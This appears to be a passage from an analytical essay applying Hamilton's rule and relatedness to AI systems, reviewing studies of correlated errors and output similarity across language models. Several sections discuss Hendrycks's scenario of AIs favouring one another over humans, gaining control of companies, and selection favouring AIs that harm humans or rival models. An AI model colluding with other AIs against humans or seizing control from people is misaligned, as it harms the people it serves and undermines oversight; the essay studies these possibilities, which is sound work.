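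In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) used agents that learn but don't reproduce. They gave each agent a short list of numbers as a made-up genotype and defined the similarity h of two agents as the fraction of positions at which their lists match. An agent's reward was its own payoff plus h times its partner's payoff.

In one experiment, 64 agents each had a different genotype, which was a list of six zeros and ones. Each agent repeatedly played a game with all the others and with itself, in which cooperating reduced the agent's payoff by c and increased its partner's by b. The agents could tell their partners apart but couldn't see their genotypes. They learned to cooperate with partners whose similarity to them was greater than c/b. When the researchers rewarded them only for their own payoffs, they never cooperated.

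This matches Hamilton's rule because of how the reward was defined. Cooperating changes an agent's reward by hb − c, and the genotypes affected behaviour only through the reward, so an agent that learns to maximise its reward will cooperate when hb > c. The experiment shows that the agents could learn to do this, but not that selection would favour it.

The measure is also absolute. Two genotypes drawn at random from the 64 match at half their positions on average, so relatedness within this population is (h − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 2h − 1. If the benefit is four times the cost, the two measures give different predictions:

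| Matching positions | Number of agents | Similarity (h) | Relatedness (R) | Cooperate if h > 0.25 | Cooperate if R > 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | no | no |
| 1 | 6 | 0.17 | −0.67 | no | no |
| 2 | 15 | 0.33 | −0.33 | yes | no |
| 3 | 20 | 0.50 | 0 | yes | no |
| 4 | 15 | 0.67 | 0.33 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.67 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

With the absolute measure, an agent cooperates with 57 of the 64 agents (including itself), and 15 of those are less similar to it than average. With the relative measure, it cooperates with only 22.

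The absolute measure isn't a mistake here, because nobody loses anything when a partner gains. Rosseau and colleagues expect this to change in a simulated world with limited food, where helping a distant relative would use up resources that could have gone to a closer one. They predict that agents there will cooperate only with closer relatives, but haven't yet tested this.

Suppose an agent gives up 1 so that a partner with two matching positions gains 4, and the three extra units come from agents of average similarity. If we count those agents' losses, the effect on the first agent's reward is −1 + 4 × 1/3 − 3 × 1/2, or about −1.17, whereas without them it would be +0.33. An agent that learned from a reward that counts these losses would stop helping this partner, as the relative measure predicts, even though its reward still used absolute similarity.

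## What follows if nearly all AI systems are alike?

Real language models have no list of six zeros and ones to compare, so researchers give several models the same questions and check how often the answers match. They usually find more agreement than they would expect from independent systems, but the size of the excess depends heavily on the baseline they subtract.

### How often do models make the same mistakes?

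Counting matching answers exaggerates the similarity of good models, because two models that are usually right will usually agree. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option on a multiple-choice question, averaged over all the questions. A language model gives every option a probability, so the measure takes account of how confident the models are as well as which option they prefer. Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would match if they made their mistakes independently. If the accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and every question has k options, it is

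a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

The first part is the chance that both models are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option. (Accuracy here means the average probability that a model gives to the right option.)

Two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree about 65% of the time if they were independent, since 0.64 + 0.04/3 is 0.653. If they actually agree 75% of the time, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and a negative score means they agree less often.

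Goel's team calculated CAPA for 130 models from Hugging Face's public leaderboard, using two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate models had higher CAPA scores, meaning their mistakes were more alike. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The researchers don't claim to know what causes it, but they suspect that switching to an unusual architecture may not be enough to avoid it.

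CAPA has the same form as relatedness, (Q − Q̄)/(1 − Q̄), but it subtracts a different baseline. CAPA is zero when two models agree as often as two hypothetical independent models would, while relatedness is zero when two models are as similar as real competitors are on average. Every pair of models in a population can therefore have a positive CAPA, but not every pair can have a positive relatedness.

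If expected agreement is the same for every pair, we can convert CAPA into relatedness by subtracting the competitors' average CAPA and dividing by 1 minus that average. If the average were 0.4, the two models above would have a relatedness of (0.28 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or −0.2, even though they agree more than chance predicts. This is relatedness only in answering exam questions, which may have little to do with how a model treats other models. CAPA also gives two copies of one model a score below 1 unless the model is certain of every answer, because a model that splits its probability between two options can disagree with its own copy.

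### What should we subtract?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs did so 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%.

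Having the same developer raised this agreement by 6.6 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2.2 on the second, after allowing for accuracy and other recorded features. These effects are small, and some of the closest pairs came from different companies, so a developer's name can be a poor guide to which models are most alike. For example, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

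Both studies may overstate similarity because they don't allow for some questions being harder than others. Suppose two models get every easy question right and half of the hard ones, and their mistakes on the hard questions are independent. If half the questions are hard, each model is 75% accurate. From their accuracy alone, we would expect both to be right or both to be wrong on 62.5% of questions, but this actually happens on 75%. If we subtract the expected agreement and rescale as CAPA does, we get a score of 1/3 for two models that have nothing in common except that they find the same questions hard.

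In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data from these two leaderboards with a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty. (Garg also worked on the earlier paper with Kim.) Most of the excess agreement shrank, and some of it went from strongly positive to slightly negative. On the Hugging Face data, two clusters of models remained, which seemed to reflect who had made the models and what they were made from. On HELM, the researchers couldn't tell whether the models were independent or so alike that the data contained nothing to compare them with.

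Their second experiment shows this problem. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models didn't look correlated. As they added models from other developers, the correlation among OpenAI's models appeared. When the data contain only similar models, their agreement looks like a result of the questions, many of which seem extremely easy or extremely hard. Relatedness is similar, since full siblings have a relatedness of 0 when we measure it against other siblings.

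Jo and colleagues treat this as a measurement problem and recommend including a diverse set of models. For Hamilton's rule, a diverse set isn't always the right one. If OpenAI's models compete only with one another, adding other developers' models would give the wrong average, even if it made the pattern clearer.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, come closer to a population average. They asked 38 models each question in ten groups of tests five times, and recorded how often two models failed with the same wrong answer. To estimate how often this would happen by chance, they used the two models' accuracies and how often the other 36 models' wrong answers matched. This allows for some wrong answers being common across models. But the estimate assumes that which questions one model fails is independent of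 which questions the other fails, so questions that are hard for many models could raise the scores.

Pairs of models mostly averaged between about 0.09 and 0.17 for shared failures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Tieman and Markou also compared the models' answers to 100 unrelated open-ended prompts. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference to shared failures, with the most similar pairs scoring 0.141 and the least similar 0.139. The second comparison measured how much space a file-compression program could save by compressing two models' answers together, after correcting for which characters the models used. The pairs most similar by this measure scored 0.167 for shared failures, and the least similar scored 0.086. Two models can be close on one measure and far apart on another, and only some of these differences predict how the models will behave on other tasks.

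People are another possible baseline. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while the usual range for two human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. The human range comes from earlier research on crowds of forecasters, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

### Do models have the same ideas?

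Models that agree on exams could still differ on questions with no single correct answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 open-ended prompts from real conversations, such as a request for a metaphor about time. Each of 25 models answered every prompt 50 times. The researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were.

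Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers from the same model usually averaged above 0.8. By this measure, a model's answers are hardly more similar to each other than to those of some other models. Some answers from different models shared whole phrases, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

For comparison, random answers from the whole collection had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. But most of these answered different prompts, and Jiang and colleagues call them a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Almost any two sensible answers to the same question will be more alike than answers to different questions, such as an advertisement for phone cases and an essay about oxygen.

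*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a stricter comparison, using pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. If we count 0.71 as zero and rescale, the original range of 0.71 to 0.82 becomes roughly 0 to 0.38.

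Some convergence remains after this correction. Pairs of answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Over 90% of the original time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues rechecked compared time to a river. But people have made that comparison since antiquity, and nobody has measured how often they would make it when given this prompt. Schaeffer's team tried a small pilot with paid volunteers and abandoned it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

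Prompts also change how alike the answers are. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid what most language models would say, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. Even so, different instructions from users can be enough to make two copies with identical weights write less alike.

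Current models seem more alike than independently designed systems would be, and the better ones may be growing more alike. None of these studies shows that they are nearly identical in every respect. However, the overall level of similarity matters surprisingly little for relatedness among AI systems.

### When only AI systems compete

None of the measurements above gives the similarity we would need for Hamilton's rule, so we'll use invented numbers. Say that an AI model has a similarity of 1 to its own copies, 0.90 to other models from its developer and 0.75 to models from other developers. A third of its competitors come from its own developer and two-thirds from others, while its copies are too few to affect the average. The competitors' average similarity to it is then

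0.90 × 1/3 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.80

and relatedness is (Q − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80):

| Recipient | Similarity (Q) | Relatedness (R) | What selection favours at a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the actor | 1 | 1 | helping if the benefit is more than 1 |
| Model from the same developer | 0.90 | 0.5 | helping if the benefit is more than 2 |
| Model from another developer | 0.75 | −0.25 | harming if the harm is more than 4 |

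Another model from the same developer is as closely related to the actor as a full sibling. A model from another developer has negative relatedness even though it is 75% similar to the actor, because the places it loses go to models that are 80% similar on average. As before, this assumes that the models inherit the behaviour and that selection acts on it. It also assumes that the actor can tell the groups apart.

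We can see why the overall level of similarity drops out by measuring difference instead. If d is the recipient's difference from the actor, 1 − Q, and d̄ is the competitors' average difference, the formula becomes

R = 1 − d / d̄

In the example, the average difference d̄ is 0.20. A model from the same developer differs from the actor by 0.10, so R is 1 − 0.10/0.20, or 0.5. A model from another developer differs by 0.25, so R is 1 − 0.25/0.20, or −0.25.

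If all the models became ten times more alike, these differences would shrink to 0.01 and 0.025. The similarities would be 0.99 and 0.975, and the average would be 0.98, but relatedness would still be 0.5 and −0.25. Whatever all the models share cancels out, so relatedness depends on the remaining differences, however small they are. Negative relatedness would therefore stay negative as the models converged, though selection would slow down because it would have only a tenth as much variation to act on.

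Relatedness does change when the competitors change. The next table uses the original similarities and varies the share of competitors that come from the actor's own developer.

| Share from the actor's developer | Average similarity | R of a model from the same developer | R of a model from another developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.765 | 0.57 | −0.06 |
| 33% | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 90% | 0.885 | 0.13 | −1.17 |

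As one developer takes over the market, its models become less related to one another, and outsiders' relatedness to them becomes strongly negative. At a 90% share, selection could favour harming an outsider even if the actor lost slightly more than the victim, though few outsiders would remain. Two models from a small developer, by contrast, are almost as closely related as these similarities allow.

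The assumption that copies are rare is probably the least realistic part of the example, since thousands of copies of a popular chatbot can run at once. If half of the competitors were copies of the actor and the other half were divided as before, the average similarity would rise to 0.90. The relatedness of a different model from the same developer would then fall from 0.5 to 0, and that of a model from another developer would fall to −1.5, even though the models themselves had not changed.

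### A population of identical copies

If every AI system is an exact copy of the same model with the same prompt, relatedness is undefined and selection has no variation to act on. The copies might help one another because their developer trained them to, but not because helpful copies had outcompeted unhelpful ones.

This changes once somebody creates a variant. Suppose a developer fine-tunes ten of 1,000 running copies to help others. Without help, each copy would leave one copy of itself in the next round. Each helper gives up half a copy so that another can leave 1.5 additional copies, and the next round is again limited to 1,000 copies.

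| Whom the variants help | Who competes for the places | Number of variants in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| One another | everyone | 19.8 |
| Random members of the population | everyone | 5.1 |
| One another | only the variants, for ten places of their own | 10 |

In the first row, a variant helps its own copies, whose relatedness to it is 1. Together, the ten variants leave 20 of the 1,010 copies, or 19.8 per 1,000. In the second row, the recipients' average relatedness is 0, so nearly all the benefit goes to models without the change that causes helping.

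The third row is the extreme case of local competition, which also cancelled the benefits of helping neighbours in Taylor's model. The variants leave 20 copies, but there is room for only ten, so one variant can gain a place only if another loses one. This could happen if a company reserved a fixed number of chips for one version of a model, whatever that version achieved.

But local competition has this effect only when it is complete. The earlier condition for helping was (Q − Q̂)B > (1 − Q̂)C, where Q̂ is the average similarity of those who lose places. Copies have a similarity of 1, so the condition becomes B > C as long as Q̂ is below 1. If even a few of the lost places belong to other models, selection favours helping a copy whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. As copies lose a larger share of the places, selection for helping weakens, but the benefit required stays the same until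 there are no other models left to displace.

### Crozier's paradox

The variants in the first row need some way to find one another. A model usually can't inspect another's weights, so it would have to rely on a sign such as a turn of phrase or a line in the prompt. Biologists call such a sign a tag, and one of them, Ross Crozier, noticed that using a tag can make it useless.

In a simple version, 70% of a population has a blue tag and 30% has an orange one. Everyone meets one random partner, and the two help each other if their tags match. Each then loses 1 by helping and gains 3 from being helped. Blue individuals find a match 70% of the time, so their average net gain is 1.4, while that of orange individuals is 0.6. The blue tag spreads until everyone has it. Every partner then matches, so helping those with the same tag means helping everyone, and the average recipient's relatedness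 is 0.

Yet some animals, plants and microbes recognise kin by genetic tags. Biologists had generally assumed that something unrelated to helping keeps the tags varied, such as parasites that have adapted to the common versions of immune genes. Scott, Grafen and West (2022) asked in *Multiple social encounters can eliminate Crozier’s paradox and stabilise genetic kin recognition* whether helping alone could preserve the variety. In their model, individuals live in groups and carry one gene for a tag and another that determines whether they help partners with the same tag. An individual whose partner has a different tag may leave and look for another partner.

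If individuals can search for partners without limit or penalty, tags stay diverse whenever kin selection favours helping partners that match. This is partly because individuals with rare tags can keep looking until they find each other, so they no longer miss out on help. A rare tag is also better evidence of kinship. Suppose a quarter of an individual's possible partners are kin who always share its tag, and the rest share it only by chance. If 1% of the population has the tag, 97% of the partners that match are kin. If 90% has it, only 27% are, barely more than the 25% expected from choosing at random.

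Individuals that never help can do well if they have a common tag, because many non-relatives help them, but they do badly if they have a rare one. Helping therefore becomes associated with rare tags. This makes those tags spread, and they lose their advantage as they become common. Crozier's original argument left out this effect because it didn't include individuals that accept help without giving any.

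Tags stay varied under fewer conditions when searching for partners takes a lot of effort or individuals meet few possible partners. Scott and colleagues think that many birds and mammals can search well enough, but that bacteria often may not be able to, because they can't move around as freely. Their result comes from equations and simulations, so it shows that helping could keep tags varied, but not that it does in any particular species.

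AI systems might search with little effort, since a program can contact many others in a short time. It is less clear whether they would find a reliable tag. When Jiang and colleagues picked out the 50 most similar answers to each prompt from all 25 models, about eight different models had written them. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the number would be about 22 if answers contained no trace of which model wrote them, and one if every model's answers were completely distinct. A model's writing therefore gives some evidence of its identity, but this evidence would weaken if models' styles converged.

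Developers could avoid the paradox by giving each new model its own tag, so that variety in tags wouldn't depend on selection. But a written tag is easy to copy, and any model that copied it could receive help without returning it.

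## Do humans belong in the reference population?

When only AI systems competed in the invented example, models from different developers had a relatedness of −0.25. Selection would therefore favour models that harm those from other developers, and it would not favour cooperation among AI systems in general. Hendrycks predicts instead that kin selection will tend to make AIs favour one another over humans, because they "will have far more kinship with one another than with us". In slides for a course on AI safety, he describes the result as "egoistic+nepotistic".

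He argues that humans and AIs are so different that an AI can't spread its own information by preserving humans. He adds that people are more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we wouldn't want AIs to treat us the way we treat cows.

Hendrycks states Hamilton's rule backwards. He says that kin selection happens only when the cost–benefit ratio is greater than relatedness, but relatedness has to be greater than the ratio. If helping has a cost of 1 and a benefit of 4, the ratio is 0.25, so his version, read literally, would let selection favour helping strangers (r = 0) and rule out helping clones (r = 1). He may have mixed it up with Hamilton's original form, in which the benefit divided by the cost must exceed 1/r. This is probably a slip, since his conclusion about humans fits the correct rule.

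The larger problem is that "more kinship with one another than with us" compares absolute similarities. Two language models are probably more alike than a model and a person. But you are also more similar to a stranger than to a chimpanzee, and your relatedness to the stranger is still zero, because the stranger's extra children displace other people, not chimpanzees. The comparison with cows has the same problem. AIs are kin to one another in general only if humans are among those who lose when an AI gains.

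### Adding humans to the example

Suppose an AI model has a similarity of 0.20 to any human. Its average similarity to competing AIs is 0.80, as before. If humans bear a fraction h of the losses when an AI gains, the competitors' average similarity is

0.80 × (1 − h) + 0.20 × h = 0.80 − 0.6h

If half the competitors are human, the average is 0.50. The relatedness of a model from another developer is then (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.5, the same as between full siblings.

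| Humans' share of the losses | Average similarity | R of a model from the same developer | R of a model from another developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 8.3% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.66 |

Relatedness between models from different developers becomes positive when humans bear more than about 8% of the losses, because average similarity to the actor, 0.80 − 0.6h, then falls below 0.75. A small share is enough because a human is 0.60 less similar to the actor than the average AI is, while a model from another developer is only 0.05 less similar. One human among twelve competitors therefore lowers the average to 0.75.

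The 8% depends on invented numbers. If a human's similarity to the actor were 0.50, humans would have to bear about 17% of the losses. If half of the competing AIs were copies of the actor, the AIs' average similarity would rise to 0.90 and the threshold would be about 21%. But in all these cases, a fairly small amount of competition with humans is enough to make the actor's relatedness to rival developers' models positive.

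The share h does not depend on how many humans there are. If an extra copy of a model runs on a chip that would otherwise have run another model, h is zero for that copy, even though the world has billions of people.

### Humans as competitors and humans as targets

In the cases so far, humans have lost out only when one AI helped another. An AI might also harm a human directly. Patel and colleagues measure relatedness to a victim relative to those who benefit from the harm, so we have to ask who gains what the human loses. It might be AIs, other humans or both.

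If only AIs benefit, the average similarity of those who gain is 0.80, and the human's relatedness is (0.20 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = −3. According to the formula, selection favours the harm as long as the AI loses less than three times what the human loses. If half of what the human loses goes to other humans, the average is 0.50 and relatedness is (0.20 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = −0.6. Selection then favours the harm only if the AI loses less than 0.6 times what the human loses.

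Suppose an AI (the actor) gives up one place and a human loses one. If AIs fill both places, they add 2 × 0.80 = 1.6 to the actor's information. Subtracting 1 for the actor's loss and 0.2 for the human's leaves a gain of 0.4. If half of the places go to humans, the two add only 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.0, and the total is −0.2.

Having more humans in the competition makes AIs more closely related to one another, but it also makes their relatedness to a human victim less negative. Anyone who argues that AIs will help one another because humans are competitors can't also use −3 for the relatedness of a human victim, unless the humans who bear the losses in one case get none of the gains in the other. That may sometimes happen. For example, if a person loses a job to an AI, another AI may be more likely than another person to do that job later.

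The calculation of −0.6 also assumes that AIs and humans share the places the actor gives up. If those places go only to AIs, we need Krupp and Maciejewski's formula with two averages, and relatedness is (0.20 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.80) = −1.5. If everything the human loses goes to other humans, relatedness is zero under either formula, and selection doesn't favour a costly attack.

### The case for counting humans

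Hendrycks gives the fullest argument that humans and AIs compete, in a story he calls speculative. Companies first use AIs for tasks such as writing emails. As the AIs prove cheaper and more reliable than people, companies stop checking their work and give them vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that hold back lose business to competitors that delegate more. Eventually AIs make the decisions that chief executives and politicians make now.

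In this story, AIs gain jobs and control that humans lose. The two could also compete for energy, land and computing power. Hendrycks imagines an AI that tries to maximise the total pleasure of all sentient beings and concludes that humans take up too much space and energy. He also expects AIs to have a large advantage because they could copy themselves almost instantly, while humans need nine months of pregnancy and about twenty years of upbringing and education.

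If a job or a megawatt of power can go to either a human or an AI, a calculation that excludes humans would miss some of those who lose out. This seems a good reason to take the 8% threshold seriously, because even modest displacement of human workers could exceed it.

But Hendrycks gives an argument, not a measurement. Krupp and Maciejewski's formula assumes that every gain is matched by an equal loss, which isn't always true of AI. An AI may do work that nobody did before, or run in a new data centre that displaces nobody. The formula also adds up everyone's gains and losses in one unit. For animals, that unit is the number of surviving offspring, but losing a job to an AI doesn't mean having one fewer child. Before we can calculate h, we have to say what the places are and why holding one lets both humans and AIs leave more successors.

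### Gaining on humans or gaining on other AIs

A more basic objection to including humans applies even if we can count such places. Natural selection changes a trait when one inherited variant replaces another. Suppose an AI has a setting in its weights that makes it help other AIs. An AI from another developer might have a different version of this setting, but a human has no version of it, so no rival version disappears when an AI replaces a human.

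Suppose a company has 100 posts. People hold 50, AIs that help other AIs hold 25, and AIs that don't help hold the other 25. The helpers give up five posts in total, which causes randomly chosen AIs to gain 20. People therefore lose 15. Helpers get half of the 20, because half of the AIs are helpers.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 35 |
| AIs that help | 25 | 30 |
| AIs that don't | 25 | 35 |
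| Helpers' share of all posts | 25% | 30% |
| Helpers' share of the AIs | 50% | 46% |

Hamilton's rule correctly predicts both results. The relatedness of a random AI to a helper is (0.5 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 1/3, when measured against all 100 post-holders. The benefit is four times the cost, so helpers increase their share of all posts. Relatedness is 0 when measured against AIs alone, so helpers become a smaller share of the AIs.

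This is consistent with the earlier finding that the choice of reference population doesn't affect the direction of selection, because that finding concerned a single population in which gains and losses added up to zero. Here, one measure predicts how many posts helpers will hold compared with everyone else, including people. The other predicts what AIs will be like, which is what Hendrycks's claim about nepotism concerns. Non-helping AIs gain posts from people without giving up any of their own, so they outgrow the helpers for as long as this continues. If people eventually have no posts left to lose, helpers will no longer gain posts at all.

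The same thing happens if an AI gives up something to harm a human and the benefits go to AIs at random. AIs that don't attack gain as much as those that do and give up nothing, so such attacks become rarer among AIs, despite the relatedness of −3. Selection among AIs would favour these attacks only if the benefits went mainly to AIs with the same tendency, such as the attacker's own copies.

This objection doesn't answer Hendrycks's wider worry, because an AI doesn't need kin to take a job from a human and keep it. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry, who has argued against Hendrycks's conclusions about current AI, still calls Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures. Selection could therefore produce AIs that take from humans without making them loyal to one another.

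### When humans choose which models to copy

Developers and customers currently have a strong influence on which models get copied. In Boudry and Friederich's terms, most AI is domesticated. A model that people find helpful gets more copies, so helping people can benefit the model itself, and relatedness isn't needed to explain the help.

In *Expanded social fitness and Hamilton's rule for kin, kith, and kind*, Queller (2011) uses the term "kith selection" for cases where an individual affects its partners in ways that come back to affect its own reproduction, whether or not the partners are relatives. Most interactions between species are of this kind. For example, a plant that feeds a fungus and gets nutrients in return doesn't have to share any genes with it.

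*Value of species and the evolution of conservation ethics* uses a similar idea to explain why people might evolve to protect other species. In its model, a quantity called "net ecological relatedness" scales the benefits that return to those who help. Despite its name, this quantity doesn't measure shared genes. A person could have good evolutionary reasons to protect a species of bee even if they were no closer to it genetically than to a species of wasp.

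Hendrycks doubts that benefits of this kind will protect humans for long. He argues that reciprocity works only while humans have something to offer, and points out that people rarely cooperate with ravens. But as long as people decide which models to run, they offer what matters most for a model's spread. His argument is stronger if AIs take over developing new AIs, as they do in his story, because people would then lose this influence.

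Human control over copying doesn't fully settle whether humans are competitors. If a manager chooses an AI over a human applicant, the manager affects how many copies the AI leaves, while the applicant loses the post. We have to treat selecting AIs and competing with them as separate roles, even though humans fill both.

### Can members of different species be related?

Biologists have already asked whether relatedness can extend beyond a species. Darwin wrote in *On the Origin of Species* that his theory would be annihilated if anyone found a structure that had formed exclusively for the good of another species. Wyatt, West and Gardner tested this idea with a model in *Can natural selection favour altruism between species?* (2013). The work also forms a chapter of Wyatt's thesis, *Coevolutionary Adaptation in Mutualisms* (2014).

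In the model, two asexual species live along an endless row of patches, and each patch holds one individual of each species. Some individuals carry an allele that makes them help their patch mate, which lowers their own fecundity by c and raises the patch mate's by b, from a baseline of 1. When an individual dies, its own clonal offspring usually replace it. Occasionally it leaves no offspring, and its two neighbours from the same species compete for the vacancy. A place therefore never passes from one species to the other, though each species affects which members of the other win places.

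A helper whose patch mate doesn't help will usually lose out to its neighbours. But if a helper of one species happens to meet a helper of the other, both have many offspring, which can spread side by side into the next patches. So selection creates a link between helpers of the two species, even though they have no recent common ancestor and don't recognise each other.

The benefit has to be very large. A chain of helpers tends to grow at its edges if b is more than about 4.8 when the cost c is tiny, or about 4.2 when c is close to 1. But mutations also produce non-helpers in the middle of a chain, who get help from their partners without giving any. For helping to keep up with these non-helpers, b has to be more than about 7.1 when c is tiny, or 6.4 when c is close to 1, so a patch mate's fecundity would have to rise from 1 to around 7 or 8. Oddly, helping evolves slightly more easily when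 it costs more, because stronger selection against isolated helpers leaves more of the remaining ones paired with each other.

Wyatt shows that the mathematics allows two answers to whether this is altruism between species. If we explain an individual's reproduction only by the genes of its own species, the helper is altruistic towards its own later relatives, who will live next to more helpful partners, and the other species only delivers the benefit. If we also include the other species' genes, helpers in that species count as relatives, and the behaviour is altruism between species. Both versions account completely for how the trait spreads.

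Wyatt gives a reason for preferring each version. Natural selection is usually described as change within a species, which supports counting only that species. But members of the other species behave as though they have their own purposes, so it may seem strange to treat them merely as instruments. Because the explanation within one species is always available, Wyatt concludes that Darwin was right.

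The model shows that a lack of common ancestors or shared places doesn't rule out relatedness between humans and AIs. But this kind of relatedness requires partners to stay together. Wyatt notes that if offspring scattered to random patches, helpers of the two species would be separated. An AI that serves whichever user comes next is in roughly the same position. A company in which helpful AIs and the people who support them expand together would be closer to the model.

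### Partners that also compete

The idea that selection can link two species in this way is older than Wyatt's model. Frank (1994) found in *Genetics of mutualism* that if individuals with a strong tendency to help live near members of another species with the same tendency, the correlation between them works much like relatedness. Selection and ecological dynamics can create this correlation even if the two species are initially distributed independently. The mathematical methods of Gardner, West and Barton (2007) also cover genetic associations between members of different species.

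*The Origin of Synergistic Symbiosis* (Frank, 1995) comes closer to the case of humans and AIs, because its two species compete for the same places as well as helping each other. Frank simulated 1,000 primitive cells containing strands of genetic material. Half the cells started with strands of one species and half with strands of the other, and cells sometimes fused, which mixed the two. Each strand had a trait that slowed its own copying but sped up the copying of the other species. Cells whose strands grew more were more likely to reproduce. A new cell received a fixed number of strands, usually twelve, drawn at random from its parent without regard to species, so a strand of one species could take a place from a strand of the other.

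Cooperation evolved only if both species already had enough of the helpful trait when they met; otherwise the trait disappeared. In some conditions, each species had to be giving up about 10% of its growth rate from the start, which Frank considers very unlikely. When both species started above this threshold, helping increased slowly for a few thousand generations, by which time neither species could grow without the other, and then increased rapidly before levelling off. The threshold was lower when cells fused less often. Frank thinks this was mainly because strands of the same species in a cell were then more closely related, though fewer fusions can also strengthen the correlation between species.

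In Frank's model, two species compete directly for places and still evolve to depend on each other. Cells with only one species avoided that competition but grew less well. Hendrycks argues that groups of AIs and humans would lose to groups made up only of AIs unless humans add value. The partners in Frank's cells do add value, but we can't tell from similarity whether humans would add enough.

Even then, helping might not last. In *The evolution of mutualism with modifiers*, Quickfall and Marshall (2017) added genes that can suppress help between species. If partners resemble each other only at the gene for helping, selection always favours suppressing it, because helping makes the rest of the helper's genome less likely to be passed on and mainly benefits copies of that one gene. Help can persist at an intermediate level if partners also resemble each other at the suppressing genes. Quickfall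 and Marshall, like Wyatt, think such help is best explained by benefits within the helper's own species, with the partner species as "vectors for altruism".

### Does human text give AIs a human inheritance?

Unlike most pairs of species, humans and AIs are connected by text, because language models learn from what humans wrote. A model can pick up people's phrases, opinions and habits of argument, and people can pick up habits from models. If a habit passes in both directions, it may have versions that both humans and AIs carry, which would answer the objection that no version of a trait in a human competes with the version in an AI.

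But a model can resemble humans without sharing an inheritance with them. Frank separates two things that biologists measure with relatedness coefficients. One is how far individuals' behaviour is correlated, which affects how much a behaviour raises or lowers fitness. The other is how faithfully an individual's genes pass to the next generation through a particular relative, such as a female's daughter or niece. Training on human text clearly makes models behave more like people. That would count as relatedness in the second sense only if helping a person led to more copies of the model's own habits in later people or models.

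In most cases, helping a person probably does little to spread a particular habit through text. A person who receives help might write more, and developers might train later models on that writing. But a model trained on a million writers would have learned very little from any one of them, and one person's writing would hardly change the next training set. Developers also filter and choose their data.

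Learning from the same human text also makes all models more alike, and whatever they all share cancels out when AIs compete only with one another. If humans compete too, learning from human text changes relatedness. Suppose it raises a human's similarity to the actor from 0.20 to 0.50, and humans are half the competitors, so average similarity rises to 0.65. Relatedness between developers then falls from 0.5 to 0.29, while the relatedness of a human victim rises from −0.6 to −0.43. Humans stay negatively related because they are still less similar to the actor than average.

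For a single habit, the result can be reversed. Suppose 80% of people and 40% of AIs have a habit that makes them help others, and all who have it pass it on. If half the competitors are human, 60% of competitors have the habit. The relatedness of a random human to an AI with the habit is then (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 0.5, and that of a random AI is −0.5. Selection on this habit would favour helping humans over other AIs, even if the AIs had nearly identical weights. Quickfall and Marshall's result suggests that this might not last, because the AI's other features could spread better if they suppressed the habit.

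Frank thinks we can choose whether to call this kin selection, as long as we make the choice clear, because selection works on correlations between partners regardless of what produced them. But the habit does have to pass to later individuals. If a developer trains it into every new model anyway, helping those who already have it doesn't affect how common it becomes.

### What each answer requires

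Humans belong in the reference population for a particular trait if three conditions hold. First, when an AI gains something that affects how much both AIs and humans pass the trait on, humans must lose a fraction of that amount. Second, humans must carry versions of the trait that can replace, or be replaced by, the versions in AIs. Third, we must want to predict how common the trait will be among humans and AIs combined. Shared habits of writing or cooperation could meet these conditions, but a setting in a model's weights can't meet the second.

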